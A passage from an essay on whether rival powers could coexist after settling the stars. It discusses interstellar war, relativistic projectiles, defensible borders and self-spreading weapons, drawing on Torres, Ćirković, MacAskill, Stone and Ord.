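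A singleton that settled many groups of galaxies would therefore break up into separate powers, however good its security technology, unless we count distant copies with the same goals as one agent. Those powers would have no common ruler and could never fight. This is a counterexample to the two-outcome view, but a defender can easily exclude it by restricting the claim to powers within reach of each other. Ming China and the Aztec Empire never fought, but that doesn't show how neighbours keep the peace. The stars of the Milky Way and the other galaxies of the Local Group will never separate in this way.

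The counterexample also depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that a permanent limit of this kind exists only if it does, and Ord warns that the standard cosmological model is not settled science.

### The argument for perpetual war in space

Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concluded that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. The article draws on a longer paper in the journal *Futures*, which argues roughly as follows:

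1. Settlers on different worlds will turn into different species, with their own religions, politics and ways of thinking.
2. Messages between them will take years or millennia, so no common government can keep order.
3. Civilisations that differ so much will not trust one another, and each will have a reason to attack before a neighbour becomes too dangerous.

The result would be constant fear and intermittent fighting. This is close to the two-outcome view applied to space, since Torres thinks that only a common authority could prevent such a war and that interstellar distance makes that authority impossible.

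Torres credits the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* with inspiring the paper. Deudney's warning about energy weapons mostly concerns our solar system. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes him as saying that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles do across the Earth. He concedes that farther out, distance prevents anything like an instant attack.

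In his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) accepts that settlement would produce great diversity but denies that diversity must lead to war. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, and that minds able to copy and redesign themselves will lose these traits. This doesn't answer Torres's third step, because fear is enough to cause an attack. The declining power in Fearon's model attacks without any inherited love of fighting. Ćirković also relies on selection when he predicts that a mind bent on building spaceships would defeat one bent on making paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. If he is right, competition will keep favouring minds that expand and defeat their rivals.

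His stronger point is that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. Only delays of millennia or more, he argues, have the effects that Torres describes. This weakens Torres's second step for nearby stars because it makes a common authority more plausible, but it doesn't show that independent powers could live in peace.

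Ćirković also argues that plunder would not be worthwhile. The defenders would have better information and shorter supply lines and, if desperate, could destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Even if 99 per cent of the galaxy were settled, an expanding power could instead take one of the billions of undefended stars. These are good reasons not to attack for gain, but they don't remove the motive for preventive war, because an attacker who wants to eliminate a future threat doesn't need to capture anything.

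Torres fears weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and more energy than 3,000 suns would release if their entire mass became energy. But a power can kill the inhabitants of a star system without moving the star. The dispute therefore depends on whether one system can destroy another and survive the retaliation.

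### What an attack on another star would take

Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light-years away, so a message and its reply take about 8.7 years. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but a projectile travels more slowly than the light from its launch, so a defender who sees the launch has some time to prepare.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Journey from Alpha Centauri | Warning | Energy of each kilogram |
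|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.7 years | 4.4 years | 3.3 megatons |
| 90% | 4.9 years | Half a year | 28 megatons |
| 99% | 4.4 years | 16 days | 131 megatons |

The target's warning time grows with distance. A projectile launched from 100 light-years away at 90 per cent of light speed arrives about 11 years after the light from its launch.

A planet is an easy target. By common estimates, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons of energy. A 30,000-tonne object moving at half the speed of light would carry as much. Launching it would take at least that much energy, or nearly 700 years of humanity's present consumption. But the sun puts out that much in about a thousandth of a second, so energy would not be an obstacle for a power that had harnessed its star.

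The projectile's speed also makes it fragile. If it hits a one-gram grain of dust at 90 per cent of light speed, the collision releases as much energy as about 28 kilotons of TNT. A defender could scatter dust or small interceptors far from home. At a distance of one light-day, a deflection of one part in four million is enough to make the projectile miss an Earth-sized planet. But the interceptors must already be in place, because a defender at home who first sees the projectile at that distance has 2.7 hours before impact. Nobody knows how well a defender could detect a cold, dark object moving that fast, or how many projectiles an attacker could send at once.

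Moving unpredictably may work better than interception. Lukas Finnveden, in a comment under Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), points out that an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area very far away, which a target can defeat by such movement. An attacker at Alpha Centauri sees its target as it was 4.37 years ago, and its beam takes another 4.37 years to arrive. In those 8.74 years, a space habitat that accelerates at a millionth of the Earth's gravity can end up 370 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it. An infrared laser would need a mirror array about 1,000 kilometres across just to keep its beam down to a width of 100 kilometres over 4.37 light-years. A guided projectile could correct its course, but each correction would take fuel and might give it away.

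A planet can't evade an attack, so a power whose people live on one is far more exposed than a power whose computers and factories are spread among small moving bodies. Having many sites also protects a power, because an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 500 hidden sites has less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all.

Occupying a distant system is harder than bombarding it. The invaders must slow down as they arrive, which takes a lot of energy and may reveal them. They must then fight a power that can draw on a whole star, using only what they brought with them.

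Distance also changes the Lag-Attack-Defence model, because the attack time now includes the journey. With projectiles at 90 per cent of light speed, an attacker can win against Alpha Centauri only if the lag and the defence time add up to more than 4.9 years. Against a star 100 light-years away, they must add up to more than 111 years. Ćirković concedes that a huge gap in technology could overcome the defender's advantage, but thinks such a gap very unlikely between two branches of humanity. He would probably be right once every power had reached the limits of technology, but he seems too confident about a period of rapid growth, when news of discoveries would take years to travel between stars.

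Retaliation in kind for an attack on Alpha Centauri would arrive about ten years after the attacker's launch. A short-sighted ruler might ignore a punishment so far off, but a power that values each year at 99 per cent of the year before would discount it by only about 10 per cent. Patience therefore helps deterrence here, although it encourages preventive war in Fearon's model. The victim must also know whom to punish, which may be difficult if it has many neighbours and the projectiles changed course on the way.

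### Frozen borders

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would happen if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. Even weak powers could hold their territory, and borders would no longer change through conquest. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but the defenders' advantage in space could be permanent if it lasted until "technological maturity", when nothing important is left to invent.

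Rival powers separated by interstellar distance would form a stable multipolar system. Once settlers had claimed all the stars within reach and technology had stopped advancing, no power could rapidly outgrow its neighbours, so the motive for preventive war would mostly disappear. The balance of power would still shift as stars aged, but very slowly, because a star like the sun lasts about ten billion years and the smallest last trillions.

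Borders will freeze only if defenders can withstand the largest attacker they could face. Suppose that a unit of resources spent on attack is worth a thousandth of a unit spent on defence, and that m is 1. One star system then has a 0.1 per cent chance of defeating an equal. An empire of 100 systems has a 9 per cent chance against a single system, and an empire of 1,000 has an even chance. The defensive advantage of "orders of magnitude" that Ćirković claims might therefore not be enough. However, an empire of 1,000 neighbouring systems in our part of the galaxy would span roughly 80 light-years. The ruler's orders would take up to 80 years to arrive, and the ruler would have to rely on distant deputies to carry them out.

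Frozen borders preserve the first division of the stars. In MacAskill's two examples, the most powerful groups at the time of settlement hold nearly everything from then on, apart from what they trade or give away, if settlers keep what they find, and the richest groups do if governments auction the stars. This division could also happen quickly. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it, so one power that controlled the sun's energy could try to claim them all.

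A power that settled other star systems first might not be able to keep control of its colonies. If defence is strong enough to stop any invader, a colony that turned against its founder could stop the founder too. So a single first settler would create a lasting singleton only if its colonies stayed loyal without the threat of force.

Robin Hanson and three co-authors published a model in 2021 in which alien civilisations expand at a constant speed and keep the space they take. When two meet, both stop, and the border between them stays fixed. Olson, who cites the model, likewise treats collisions as limits on a civilisation's growth. The fixed border is a simplification that makes it possible to calculate how much space each civilisation fills. The model does not represent fighting at the border, so it is not evidence that real borders would hold.

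### Weapons that spread

Stone expects attackers to win in the long run and thinks no defence will be good enough at the limits of technology. People built their countries over thousands of years, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour.

Stone worries most about weapons that spread by themselves. Machines could copy themselves from star to star, killing every civilisation they found. Two other weapons would rely on hypothetical physics. "Strange matter" might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact, and "vacuum decay" would create a bubble of altered physics that expanded at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Stone considers self-copying machines certain to be possible, and guesses that strange matter has a 20 per cent chance of being possible and vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance. If any of these weapons worked as feared, one reckless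 power could destroy every other power in its galaxy.

Toby Ord illustrates the problem with a small model in the comments under the essay. In each century, every planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all planets. Survivors can resettle the dead planets unless all of them die in the same century. For a small number of planets n, the risk to the whole civilisation is about

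0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

In Ord's example, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent a century with one planet and 1 per cent with two. It falls to a minimum of seven in a million with six planets, then rises as more are added, reaching 63 per cent with a million. Ord says the figures are arbitrary, but they illustrate that having more settlements helps only against disasters that stay local.

On Stone's assumptions, several independent powers in the same galaxy can't last, and neither can a war between them, because somebody eventually releases the weapon unless a single authority prevents it. Stone therefore calls for a government that spreads with the settlers or ahead of them, that nobody can overthrow, and that can see and stop every dangerous project. This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and Stone compares it to God. Because messages between stars are slow, it would need an enforcer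 at every star. Stone returned to possible solutions in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*.

Ord suggests ways to reduce the danger without watching everyone so closely. Most settlements could contain only robots that gather energy, or people who live in virtual worlds and cannot affect anything outside, so they would be unable to build such weapons. He would also like a common constitution that bans hostile acts and advanced weapons. Whether that would amount to a singleton depends on who enforces it and whether a settlement could leave.

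Finnveden doubts that the weapons would work so well, because an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they multiplied. Stone had already argued, in a note to the essay, that a machine able to study a defence could redesign itself to get past it. But the defender could use a whole star's energy to redesign its defences too, so Stone's argument does not show that the machine would win. No known defence could stop vacuum decay, however. Finnveden points out that Stone's 50 per cent for vacuum decay draws on a survey about whether it is possible in principle, and that the physicists who answered thought it much less likely that technology could cause it. If any star system can cause it, lasting peace among many powers within reach of each other depends on none of them ever doing so.

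### The six conditions among the stars

The table applies the test to powers in isolated groups of galaxies and to neighbouring star systems with strong defences.

| Condition | Isolated groups of galaxies | Neighbouring stars with strong defences | Known physics or guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers survive an attack | Yes, because no attack can arrive | Yes, if they scatter and keep moving | Travel times and energies are known; detection and interception are guesses |
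| No common authority | Yes | Yes, unless all settlers bring the same enforcer | The delay in messages is known; the loyalty of distant deputies is a guess |
| No gain from striking first | Yes | Probably, if hidden forces can retaliate | Mostly guesses about weapons and about identifying the attacker |
| Survives growth, entrants and mistakes | Yes | Only if no new weapon defeats the defence and nobody releases one that spreads | An end to invention is a guess, and so is vacuum decay |
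| Lasts | Yes, if the expansion keeps accelerating | Only if the yearly risk of collapse falls fast enough | The acceleration has good evidence behind it; the yearly risk is unknown |
| Not simply assumed | Follows from the standard cosmology | Partly, since distance helps defenders | Nobody has shown how large the defenders' advantage would be |

Even if powers in different star systems could defend their borders, several powers would first have to reach other stars. Until then they share one solar system, where the lasers Deudney describes could strike within minutes. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could also seize the solar system's unclaimed resources. Its rivals might then never get star systems of their own.
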